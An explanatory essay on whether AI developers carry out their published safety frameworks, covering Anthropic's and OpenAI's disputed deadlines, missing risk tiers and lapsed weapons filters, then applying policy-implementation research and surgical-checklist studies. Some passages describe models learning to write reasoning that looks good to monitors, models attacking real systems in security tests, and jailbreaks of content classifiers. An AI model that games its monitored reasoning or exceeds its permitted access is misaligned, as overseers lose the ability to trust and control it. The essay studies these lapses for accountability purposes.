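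In April 2026, Anthropic was accused of missing a deadline in its own safety policy over Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of the policy required that whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, but many of its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, whose systems much of the internet depends on. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a commentary posted online, argued that the partners' early access was already a public deployment, so the discussion came late.

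One reader objected that a deployment is public only if any member of the public can use the model, which was not true of Mythos Preview even after the announcement. Others answered that Anthropic had cited the rule in its system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests the company thought a limited release could count as public. The policy did not define public deployment.

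A second rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish the same kind of discussion after "determining" that a model used only inside the company posed significant extra risk. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. But the policy set no deadline for making the determination, so the 30 days may never have started. According to the commentary, Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and may also have broken this one. The commentary also expressed doubt that either possible breach mattered much, except as a sign of whether the company could follow its own checklist. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for updates between risk reports.

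In all four disputes, the company preferred the reading that required less of it. This is partly because nobody complains when a company reads a rule strictly. But Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old version created an "enormous amount of pressure" to find models harmless, though he did not think the pressure had led to unreasonable decisions.

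### The missing risk tiers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework for this law, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September, and had rated these models only under its older Preparedness Framework.

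OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, but neither statement explains the missing tiers.

Forlini describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as a commitment to give each model a tier from one to three in four areas, with different safeguards for each tier. The text is less definite. OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but not specifically the tiers. The text doesn't list safeguards for each tier, and it defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

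How much readers lose depends on the area. The top tier for hacking is very close to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can work out roughly which tier it belongs in. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons also resembles the older document's High threshold. The Preparedness Framework has no full counterpart to the loss-of-control tiers. It covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the new tiers also concern whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring.

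The charge is therefore strongest for loss of control. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, so readers could reasonably expect to see some results. OpenAI did include relevant alignment evaluations in Astra's system card, but Forlini found no section in any of the three cards corresponding to loss of control or to the other areas. Whether this breaks the framework depends on how much a promise of "details" requires.

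Three missing ratings in a row, covering OpenAI's main releases, are unlikely to be an oversight. They suggest that either OpenAI decided not to publish the ratings or its staff were still working from the older document.

### One document for regulators, another for decisions

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate framework for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic lists it beside the Responsible Scaling Policy in an online description of its safety commitments.

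OpenAI's regulatory document is broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework but vaguer about what the company has to do. It covers more kinds of risk, and it includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is about harms on a far larger scale. In the regulatory document, OpenAI undertakes to apply "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, which the company itself judges. Only the Preparedness Framework contains instructions such as halting development at the Critical threshold.

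There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A company might also promise less if it could be fined for breaking any promise, and a separate voluntary document lets it set stricter goals than the law requires.

But a company can follow its legal document while breaking the promises it is known for. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. At OpenAI, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a rule in the voluntary Preparedness Framework that linked a High hacking rating to safeguards against misalignment. The company's legal document, the Frontier Governance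 Framework, has no such rule. If OpenAI released a similar model now without those safeguards, it might violate its voluntary framework and still comply with the legal one, although SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

### Anthropic's weapons filters

Frameworks have sometimes led companies to prepare for a danger before it arrived. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. It would adjust access for different groups of users and screen requests and answers with classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would find and patch jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions.

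Anthropic introduced the protections seven months later, with Claude Opus 4. This is good evidence that the policy affected what the company did, because the rule and the plan came first and Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. The filters also have a drawback. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an otherwise rather appreciative commentary, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the classifiers on a later model, Mythos 5, "draconian" in how much biology they block.

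But Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included the most serious safeguard lapse the company has disclosed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging that would have flagged the traffic for review.

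Anthropic's 2024 plan allowed weaker filters in special cases, such as safety testing, if the company first vetted the partner carefully. On the contractor platforms, outside vendors did the vetting, and according to the risk report, many of them could not have screened out even people with limited ability to build a weapon. Both the filters and the vetting meant to compensate for their absence had therefore failed on these platforms.

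After finding the problem, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful conversations.

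The cause seems to have been an oversight that the company's risk assessment did not catch. Anthropic admits that its first risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

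The August report also described lapses in training. To spot bad intentions, Anthropic monitors the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This works less well if training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, because the model can then learn to write what looks good. According to the report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic had accidentally trained on the reasoning in this way in several runs, and had more than once believed it had fixed nearly all the causes and then found more. Separately, filters meant to keep certain material out of the training data had not worked properly for several generations of models, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic attributed this partly to poor communication between teams.

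Anthropic agreed that something had gone wrong in these cases, unlike in the disputes over wording. Clearer drafting would not have prevented these gaps between policy and practice, because staff believed a safeguard was working when it wasn't.

### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case linking a threshold to a company's actions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the model might warrant a Critical rating, one day after concluding that it could not rule this out. It paused some internal work and planned a more restricted release. OpenAI said the model's most advanced hacking functions would go first to a group of testers, and then to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

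When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its *Safety overview* described stronger protections against harmful hacking, whether by malicious users or by the model itself. The company had also isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. It attributed the stronger protections to Astra's hacking ability and Critical rating. Even with that rating, OpenAI released Astra about a month after first announcing it, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

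It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview is a rough comparison, because that model was also exceptionally good at hacking but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the large increase in ability had led it to withhold the model from general release and offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. *Overview*, a summary of that system card, attributes the decision to the model's hacking ability and not to any requirement of the policy. On one test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

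Anthropic therefore restricted a model more severely than OpenAI did, although only OpenAI was acting under a rule. Astra's safeguards can't simply be credited to the Preparedness Framework, although the framework probably made OpenAI decide sooner and announce its decision. Zvi Mowshowitz expects both companies to act on an obvious danger even where no threshold covers it. He also expects them to change a threshold, or get around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. On that view, the company's judgement at the time decides whether a model is released, even though advance commitments were supposed to constrain that judgement.

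A framework can also lead a company to practise for a duty it does not yet have. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes this work as practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which until then had applied mainly to serious misuse by people. It found the risk very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and one from METR. Anthropic later published similar reports on more capable models, so the exercise seems to have become part of its normal work.

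### Why the most open companies can look the worst

An outsider learns of a lapse only if someone notices it and someone makes it public. Suppose one company has ten lapses in a year, finds eight and publishes all eight, while another has twenty, finds five and publishes one. The first company has half as many lapses and is much better at finding them, but it looks eight times worse in the public record.

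Differences in disclosure probably affect the comparison between Anthropic and its competitors. The Next Web observed that no competitor had published anything about its own safeguards comparable to Anthropic's August report. Anthropic is unlikely to be the only developer that has left a filter off by mistake. The company said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

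In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic began to review its own test transcripts and found similar incidents. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would have found the incidents later, if at all, and its record would have looked better in the meantime.

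Publishing an argument also exposes it to criticism. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR so that METR could assess one part of the February risk report, on whether AI might dangerously speed up research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A developer that publishes no such argument can't be faulted for supporting it poorly. Precise promises also expose a company to criticism, because breaking one is more obvious than breaking a vague promise to test "as appropriate." Anyone could see that xAI had exceeded its 50% limit, and Anthropic could be three days late only because it had set itself a deadline.

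The bias does not always favour secretive companies, because routine compliance rarely makes news and a watchdog looking for violations has little reason to record it. The public record therefore omits many failures and many successes, in unknown proportions. The cases above can show how companies fail to follow their frameworks, but not how often they fail or which company is the most reliable.

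Studies that score companies' conduct, like the one on earlier voluntary commitments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited, partly measure how much companies disclose when they rely on public information. Giving credit only for documented work penalises companies that did good work without describing it, and deducting marks for known violations penalises companies that report their own.

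Even a candid company decides what to leave out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft of the August report. The review, which Anthropic published, called the report largely faithful but objected that the company had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have described the incident in general terms. Zvi Mowshowitz considers the report mildly good news if the failures in it are representative, and bad news if Anthropic is holding back worse ones.

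In a later assessment of the security-test incidents, Anthropic said it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Fixed criteria would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing case, but Anthropic's reports would be comparable with other developers' only if those developers adopted the same criteria and searched for problems equally hard.

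## What does research on public policy say about plans that other people must carry out?

Governments had trouble with written plans long before AI companies did. A legislature passes a law or funds a programme, and agencies, local officials and private firms must then carry it out. Political scientists call this stage implementation, and they have studied since the 1970s why it so often disappoints. In *And the rest is implementation*, Hupe and Hill (2016) argue that treating implementation as a technical matter that follows once the goals are settled only partly explains why policies disappoint, because it neglects ambiguity and conflict.

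### Seventy agreements in Oakland

The field's best-known case is a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) traced what became of it, and the book's subtitle includes the words "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All".

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, was to pay for a hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease the terminal, expand its business and hire workers from minority groups. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the money was available, local participants seemed to favour the plan and there was little sign of conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

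Pressman and Wildavsky attribute this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve various steps and keep to the agreements they had made. They call this difficulty "the complexity of joint action".

To illustrate the problem, Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the project needed and calculated the chance of getting them all. If each agreement has the same chance *p*, and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰. With a 99% chance for each agreement, the project has about a 50% chance of success. At 95% this falls to about 3%, and at 90% to less than 0.1%. A 90% chance of success for the project would require a chance of about 99.85% for each agreement.

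In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that probability theory offers more hope than this, because officials can do more than ask each participant once and accept the answer. Some made-up numbers show how much difference Bowen's tactics could make:

- **Persistence.** Suppose each approval has a 90% chance, and officials who fail can try once more with the same chance. Each approval then has a 99% chance overall, and the project's chance rises from under 0.1% to about 50%. A third try would raise it to 93%.
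- **Packaging.** If officials bundle the 70 agreements into ten packages, and each package has a 95% chance, the project has a 60% chance.
- **Bandwagons.** One participant's agreement can make the next more likely. If the first five have a 90% chance each, and their support raises the chance for each of the other 65 to 99.9%, the project has a 55% chance.

Bowen also suggested cutting the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements. This makes success more likely, partly because success then requires achieving less. Similarly, when an AI company drops a commitment it has struggled to keep, its adherence improves whether or not the change makes anyone safer.

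Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, later re-examined the original model and concluded that its "proof" depended on its assumptions and the method of calculation. Alexander also found no empirical basis for the probabilities. Nobody had measured how often agencies agree, so the 50% and the 3% are not empirical estimates. The model does show that a plan can fail even if nobody opposes it, when it needs many separate people to act and gives each of them only one chance.

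Pressman and Wildavsky went further, writing that people should normally expect that "new programs will fail to get off the ground" (quoted in *Can Implementation Work?*). This is a lot to conclude from one project. O'Toole observes that they fitted the theory to the story afterwards, and calls their claim to have had almost no predecessors dubious. Early researchers also tended to pick programmes that had failed, and the political scientist Bo Rothstein, quoted in Hill and Hupe's textbook *Implementing Public Policy*, called implementation research largely "misery research".

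### The view from the top

Other researchers wanted to know why some programmes did better than others. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian took what became known as the top-down approach, which starts from an official decision and asks how far people carried it out and whether it achieved its objectives. In *The Conditions of Effective Implementation* (Sabatier and Mazmanian) they listed five conditions that help a law succeed, and they later settled on six:

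- The policy has clear and consistent objectives.
- It rests on an adequate causal theory, meaning a sound idea of how the officials' actions will produce the intended result.
- The law is set up to encourage compliance. For example, it has few veto points, where somebody can block progress, and it gives the work to an agency that supports the policy.
- The officials who carry it out are committed and skilled.
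- Interest groups, legislators and executives continue to support it.
- Social and economic conditions do not change in ways that seriously undermine that support or the causal theory.

Policy writers can deal with the first three conditions in advance, but the others depend mostly on later events. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of the last condition failing, at least by the company's own account. Anthropic had come to think that pausing alone would achieve little if careless competitors carried on.

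Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, reviewed more than twenty applications of the list and described his evaluation as "not entirely disinterested". Veto points proved important. For example, California's coastal commissions were more successful at protecting scenic views than at giving the public access to beaches, because they had all the legal authority they needed to protect views but needed the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies to provide access.

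Results also depended on a policy's causal theory, meaning its assumptions about how its measures would achieve its goals. American air pollution authorities were better at regulating car emissions than at getting people to drive less, because they understood and controlled more of the factors involved. When those assumptions are wrong, carrying out the measures falls short of the goals.

The first condition, clear and consistent objectives, did worst. Sabatier called the emphasis on it "a mistake" because very few programmes had such objectives, even after a decade. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and local research needs while also fitting into a national system with transferable credits. After ten years they were satisfactory on all of these standards, though excellent on few. Sabatier suggested judging programmes by whether they stay within an acceptable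 range on every objective. Support from the agency doing the work was probably the most consistently important condition.

Most safety frameworks have conflicting objectives, since companies want to limit severe risks while continuing to develop and sell their models. Sabatier's findings suggest that who carries out a framework, and whether they believe in it, may matter more than sharper wording.

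Sabatier also thought that researchers had been judging programmes too early, typically after four to six years. Several that had looked like failures looked better after ten years, because their supporters had learned from experience. When early evaluations exposed serious problems in an American programme of extra schooling for disadvantaged children, its supporters used the findings to strengthen the law. The oldest AI safety framework dates only from 2023, so poor early results do not prove that such frameworks cannot work. But AI companies release new models every few months and may not have ten years to learn.

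### The view from the front line

Bottom-up researchers start with the people who carry out a policy. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For instance, a city may have a policy on minor offences, but its effect on residents depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

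Front-line workers have this influence because they have too much to do and considerable discretion in how they do it. Teachers are supposed to respond to each child but have large classes, so they develop ways of handling the children as a group. A welfare office with too many applicants has to ration its staff's time. Staff take shortcuts that their managers have not approved and may contradict official policy, but the organisation might not be able to function without these shortcuts.

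Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules would solve the problem, partly because many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, and partly because society wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. Rules can also become so numerous and contradictory that staff have to choose which ones to apply. Police officers, for example, could not make an arrest for every offence they see.

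Professionals can also use one rule to get around another. American hospitals for military veterans were not allowed to treat outpatients, but they could see people who needed tests before being admitted. Many doctors seem to have used this exception to give outpatient care to patients who they thought needed it but whom they did not intend to admit. When the system began to allow outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Of these, 51 came straight from the pre-admission list, which shrank from 122 patients to 73.

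AI developers have front-line staff too, although most of them never meet the public. They decide whether a model that failed a test should get another attempt with better tools, or which of a thousand alerts to read before the end of the day. A framework may require "thorough" testing, but a tester with three days to do two weeks of work has to decide what counts as thorough.

Richard Elmore turned this way of thinking into a method for designing policy, which he called backward mapping. The planner starts at the bottom, with the behaviour that the policy is supposed to change, and works back up through the organisation, asking at each level how that unit can affect the behaviour and what resources it would need to do so. A conventional planner starts with the intentions of the people at the top and works down through the instructions that each level will need.

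Suppose an AI company wants to stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon. A conventional plan might begin by making an executive responsible for misuse, while a backward map would begin with the user's request. A filter has to detect that request, so an engineer has to make sure the filter runs on every service that gives people access to the model. The engineer therefore needs a complete list of those services, and a manager has to give someone the time and authority to maintain it. Drawing the backward map could reveal a service that everyone had forgotten, which a chart of executives' responsibilities probably would not.

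Bottom-up researchers also notice influences unrelated to the official policy. Sabatier cites Kenneth Hanf's study of pollution control in the Netherlands, in which Hanf concluded that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected companies' efforts more than the government's pollution programmes did. Someone who studied only AI companies' frameworks could likewise mistakenly credit them for precautions that customers, insurers or a recent accident had prompted.

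Sabatier objected that the bottom-up approach takes people's attitudes and resources as given. A researcher who interviewed California's coastal officials would have found them very sympathetic to protecting the environment, but might never have learned that the law's drafters had arranged the appointments to produce that result. Similarly, interviews with a company's safety advisers could reveal how cautious they are, but not whether the chief executive chose them for their caution or avoided more cautious candidates.

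### Ambiguity and conflict

By the 1990s researchers had identified many factors that might affect implementation. Richard Matland spoke of three hundred, and thought the field needed a way to organise them more than it needed new ones. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Matland, 1995), he argued that the two schools disagreed partly because top-down researchers tended to study fairly clear policies, while bottom-up researchers tended to study more uncertain ones.

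Matland classified policies by two features. Ambiguity is how unclear the goals are, or the means of reaching them. Conflict is how far the people involved disagree about the policy because their interests or aims differ. Together they produce four kinds of implementation, each with its own deciding factor:

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Administrative:* resources decide. Example: eradicating smallpox | *Political:* power decides. Example: busing pupils to desegregate schools |
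| **High ambiguity** | *Experimental:* local conditions decide. Example: Head Start, a programme for preschool children | *Symbolic:* the strength of coalitions decides. Example: community action agencies, which were meant to fight poverty locally |

When people agree on a clear task, as they did with smallpox eradication, it gets done if they have enough money, staff and equipment. The policy on school busing was clear but many people opposed it, so the result depended on who could force or persuade the others. Head Start had broad support but no settled method, so local programmes developed differently depending on who ran them and where. Community action agencies had vague goals that still provoked strong disagreement, and their results varied with the balance of power between local groups.

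Hill and Hupe like that Matland treats ambiguity and conflict as normal features of policy. Much top-down advice is to remove them, which policymakers often cannot do and may not want to. But Hill and Hupe question how easily anyone can assign a real policy to one of the four cells, and note that ambiguity and conflict often affect each other. Vague wording, for example, can help people agree on a text by postponing their argument until someone has to apply it.

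Researchers have applied the matrix to more recent public programmes. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation* uses it to examine a programme of new care models in England, where officials had to balance local designs against centrally chosen solutions. Matland did not write about companies' own rules, so applying the matrix to a safety framework extends his model, and nobody has tested that extension. The matrix still helps explain why some of a framework's duties should be much easier to carry out than others.

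**Publishing a document on time** is mostly administrative. The date is clear and few people have a reason to oppose it, so success depends on whether someone has the job and enough time to do it. The duty is harder to meet if the event that sets the deadline is unclear, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. It can also be harder if the document would embarrass the company, because some people would then prefer it to be late or short.

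**Judging whether a model has reached a threshold** is highly ambiguous, because there is no agreed way to measure something like "significant" help with a weapon. How much conflict the judgment causes depends on what a positive answer would require. If the safeguards for the next level are ready, there is little reason to resist declaring that the model has reached the threshold, and the task is experimental. The result then depends on local conditions, such as which tests the staff choose and how much time they have. Anthropic was close to this situation when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

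If a positive answer would mean shelving a finished model, the same judgement becomes symbolic in Matland's sense. The evidence does not settle the question and people have strong reasons to want different answers, so the outcome depends on which group inside the company is stronger. Staff who want to launch and staff who want to wait can sincerely disagree about what the same test results mean. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the company followed its rule, because the rule allows more than one answer.

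**Delaying a profitable release** is political if the framework clearly requires the delay. Everyone knows what they are supposed to do, and doing it could cost the company a lot of money. The matrix implies that the result depends on whether the people who favour delay can make it happen. They need the authority to stop a launch, or the support of someone who has it, and more staff or better tests would not help them much. At OpenAI, the chief executive has that authority unless the board overrules him.

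Clearer rules still help somewhat here, because outsiders can more easily see when a company breaks them. But they do not remove the conflict, as the dispute over xAI's numerical limit for dishonesty showed.

Matland also pointed out that "successful implementation" can mean either that officials did what the law required or that the law achieved its goals. He thought that when an official document has explicit goals, success means being faithful to those goals. By that standard, people who follow a plan have not implemented it successfully if the plan is inadequate to meet its goals.

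### From many agencies to one company

The Oakland project depended on several organisations, none of which could give orders to the others. An AI developer has one chain of command, so an executive can quickly settle a disagreement between the testing team and the engineers about who should fix a filter. Sabatier recommended the top-down approach where one body dominates, as it does here, and the bottom-up approach for areas such as job training that involve many independent organisations.

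Even under a single chain of command, a plan is not carried out automatically. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) quotes a definition of implementation that can apply to a single organisation: whether it can bring people and materials together and motivate those people to carry out its stated objectives. In *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation*, Montjoy and O'Toole also drew on research about organisations, and suggested that some problems might be predictable from the policy itself before anyone tries to carry it out.

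Bowen's more optimistic calculations of the odds of getting every agreement usually fit better inside a company, where it is easier to ask again, bundle decisions together or win over one influential person first. The effect of extra approvals also depends on what is being approved. They made the Oakland programme less likely to succeed, because nobody could build the hangar without them, but they make the public safer when an AI company needs approval to release a dangerous model.

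Suppose five people must all approve a release, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous model half the time. If they judge independently, the model gets through only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The same multiplication made the Oakland project look hopeless, but here the low chance of unanimous approval is a safeguard.

This only works if the release can't go ahead without the signatures. If it goes ahead unless somebody stops it, the people who want a delay need a series of agreements instead. A tester has to report the problem, the safety advisers have to recommend a delay, and the chief executive has to accept their advice. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, the delay happens only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI's framework is closer to this second arrangement, because leadership can decide without waiting for its safety advisers. Even five required signatures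 offer little protection if the same executive appoints all five people and they know what answer he wants.

A bigger difference from the public programmes is that a company can rewrite its own rule. Many of the tools that Sabatier and Mazmanian recommended, such as sanctions and a careful choice of agency, rest on the assumption that the people carrying out a law cannot change it whenever they like. An AI company's leaders in effect both make the rules and carry them out. When supporters of the American schooling programme learned that it was not working, they got the law strengthened. A company that learns that its framework is not working can strengthen it, but it can also lower the requirement, as most of the changes that Zhu traced did.

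Frequent rewriting also makes a framework hard to evaluate. Some bottom-up researchers argued that policies change so much during implementation that it makes little sense to separate making a policy from carrying it out. Sabatier replied that without this distinction there would be no fixed policy to evaluate and no way to tell how it had changed. His reply is relevant to AI companies because outsiders who lack the old versions of a framework cannot see whether the company has changed its goals.

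Lipsky's findings probably apply best to AI companies, since he was writing about staff and managers within the same organisation. Too little time, unclear instructions and different priorities can affect a testing team as easily as a welfare office. Lipsky often describes managers who want a policy carried out and staff who bend it to suit their work. In an AI company this may be reversed, with safety staff caring more about the framework than the executives who have to meet a launch date. The staff's discretion could then protect the framework, for example if a tester runs an extra trial that nobody asked for. It is unclear which pattern is more common at the leading developers, because so little about their daily work is public.

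The single chain of command also covers only the company itself. Anthropic, for instance, left the vetting of its contractors to outside vendors. Business customers who connect a model to their own systems decide which passwords it gets and whether anyone reads the logs. The developer can put conditions in a contract or cut off a customer's access, but it cannot give orders to the customer's staff, which puts it in the same position as the agency in Oakland.

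## Why does the same procedure work in one organisation and not in another?

Political scientists usually study one programme at a time, so they can seldom tell whether it failed because of the plan or the place. Medical researchers can compare how the same written procedure works in different places, because hospitals in many countries have adopted the same procedures and count how many patients die or fall ill. Two such procedures had impressive results in their first large studies but disappointing ones when governments tried to spread them.

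### One checklist in eight hospitals, then in 101

The operating team goes through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require people to talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon explains how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient might lose.

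*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell by almost half and major complications by more than a third.

These hospitals received much more than a written checklist. Each had a local researcher in charge, the support of its administrators, and a full-time data collector. The local researcher identified where the hospital's care was weakest, adapted the checklist to the hospital's routines, and taught it to staff in one to four operating rooms. The main investigators visited every site. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

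From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
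| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Day cases | about 10% | about 61% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced either one. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths, but complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three. Yet after June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

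### Competing explanations for Ontario

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, thought the study was too small to detect a real benefit. He pointed out in *When checklists work and when they don't* that it covered only a few months and included many operations that almost nobody dies from, such as eye surgery. Urbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. Their estimate for the odds of death ranged from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but not the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from American veterans' hospitals, where surgical teams also had a day of training. The checklist may therefore have had a modest benefit in Ontario that the study could not confirm.

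Some critics claimed more than that. Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a commentary whose authors include two leaders of Toronto's part of the original study, took the P value of 0.07 to mean 93% confidence that 70 people had died because the checklist was not used. But a P value measures how surprising the data would be if the checklist did nothing, not how likely it is that the checklist saves lives.

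A low starting death rate probably does not explain Ontario's result, because its surgeons clearly still had deaths to prevent. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, but this was partly because so many of Ontario's operations were day cases. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist and 1.58% after it, while the eight hospitals started at 1.5%. The comparison is rough, since Ontario also counted deaths after patients went home.

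More plausibly, staff were already doing much of what was on the checklist, so a reminder would have added little. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a reply to their critics, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) noted that North American hospitals had long marked the site of an operation and monitored patients' oxygen.

Many critics suspected that Ontario's staff had ticked the boxes without doing the work. The hospitals reported their own compliance, usually through a nurse in the operating room, and according to Longwoods nobody audited the figures. Gawande cites a similar case in the United Kingdom, where almost all hospitals reported adopting the checklist but observers found that staff followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, wrote in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study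 that "gaming is universal" and that the checklist had probably failed because "it was not actually used" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*).

Poor use of the surgical checklist may well explain Ontario's result, but nobody systematically observed operating rooms there to find out. Urbach and colleagues objected that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might not work. If poor use can explain every bad result, no result can count against the checklist unless someone measures its use independently.

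Comparing patients' outcomes by how fully staff completed a surgical checklist can also mislead. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for 39% of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist, while patients with partly completed or blank checklists did no better than before. But staff were most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so much of the difference probably came from how ill the patients were.

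The last explanation concerns training. Ontario did not require formal team training, and only nine of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had written their own version. Staff did have some preparation, since 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or some other special measure. But Leape said the preparation has to change how people treat each other. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he argued that the checklist is really a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient. For this to work, the surgeon has to invite questions from people who are used to taking orders.

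Gawande gives Scotland as an example of doing it properly, with a local champion in every hospital and several years of monitoring and support. Death rates there fell by an average of 0.06% a year, presumably meaning percentage points. Ontario's rate fell by the same amount between two periods about nine months apart. Scotland's record is more convincing because the decline lasted for years, but it was no faster than Ontario's, and neither place had a comparison group.

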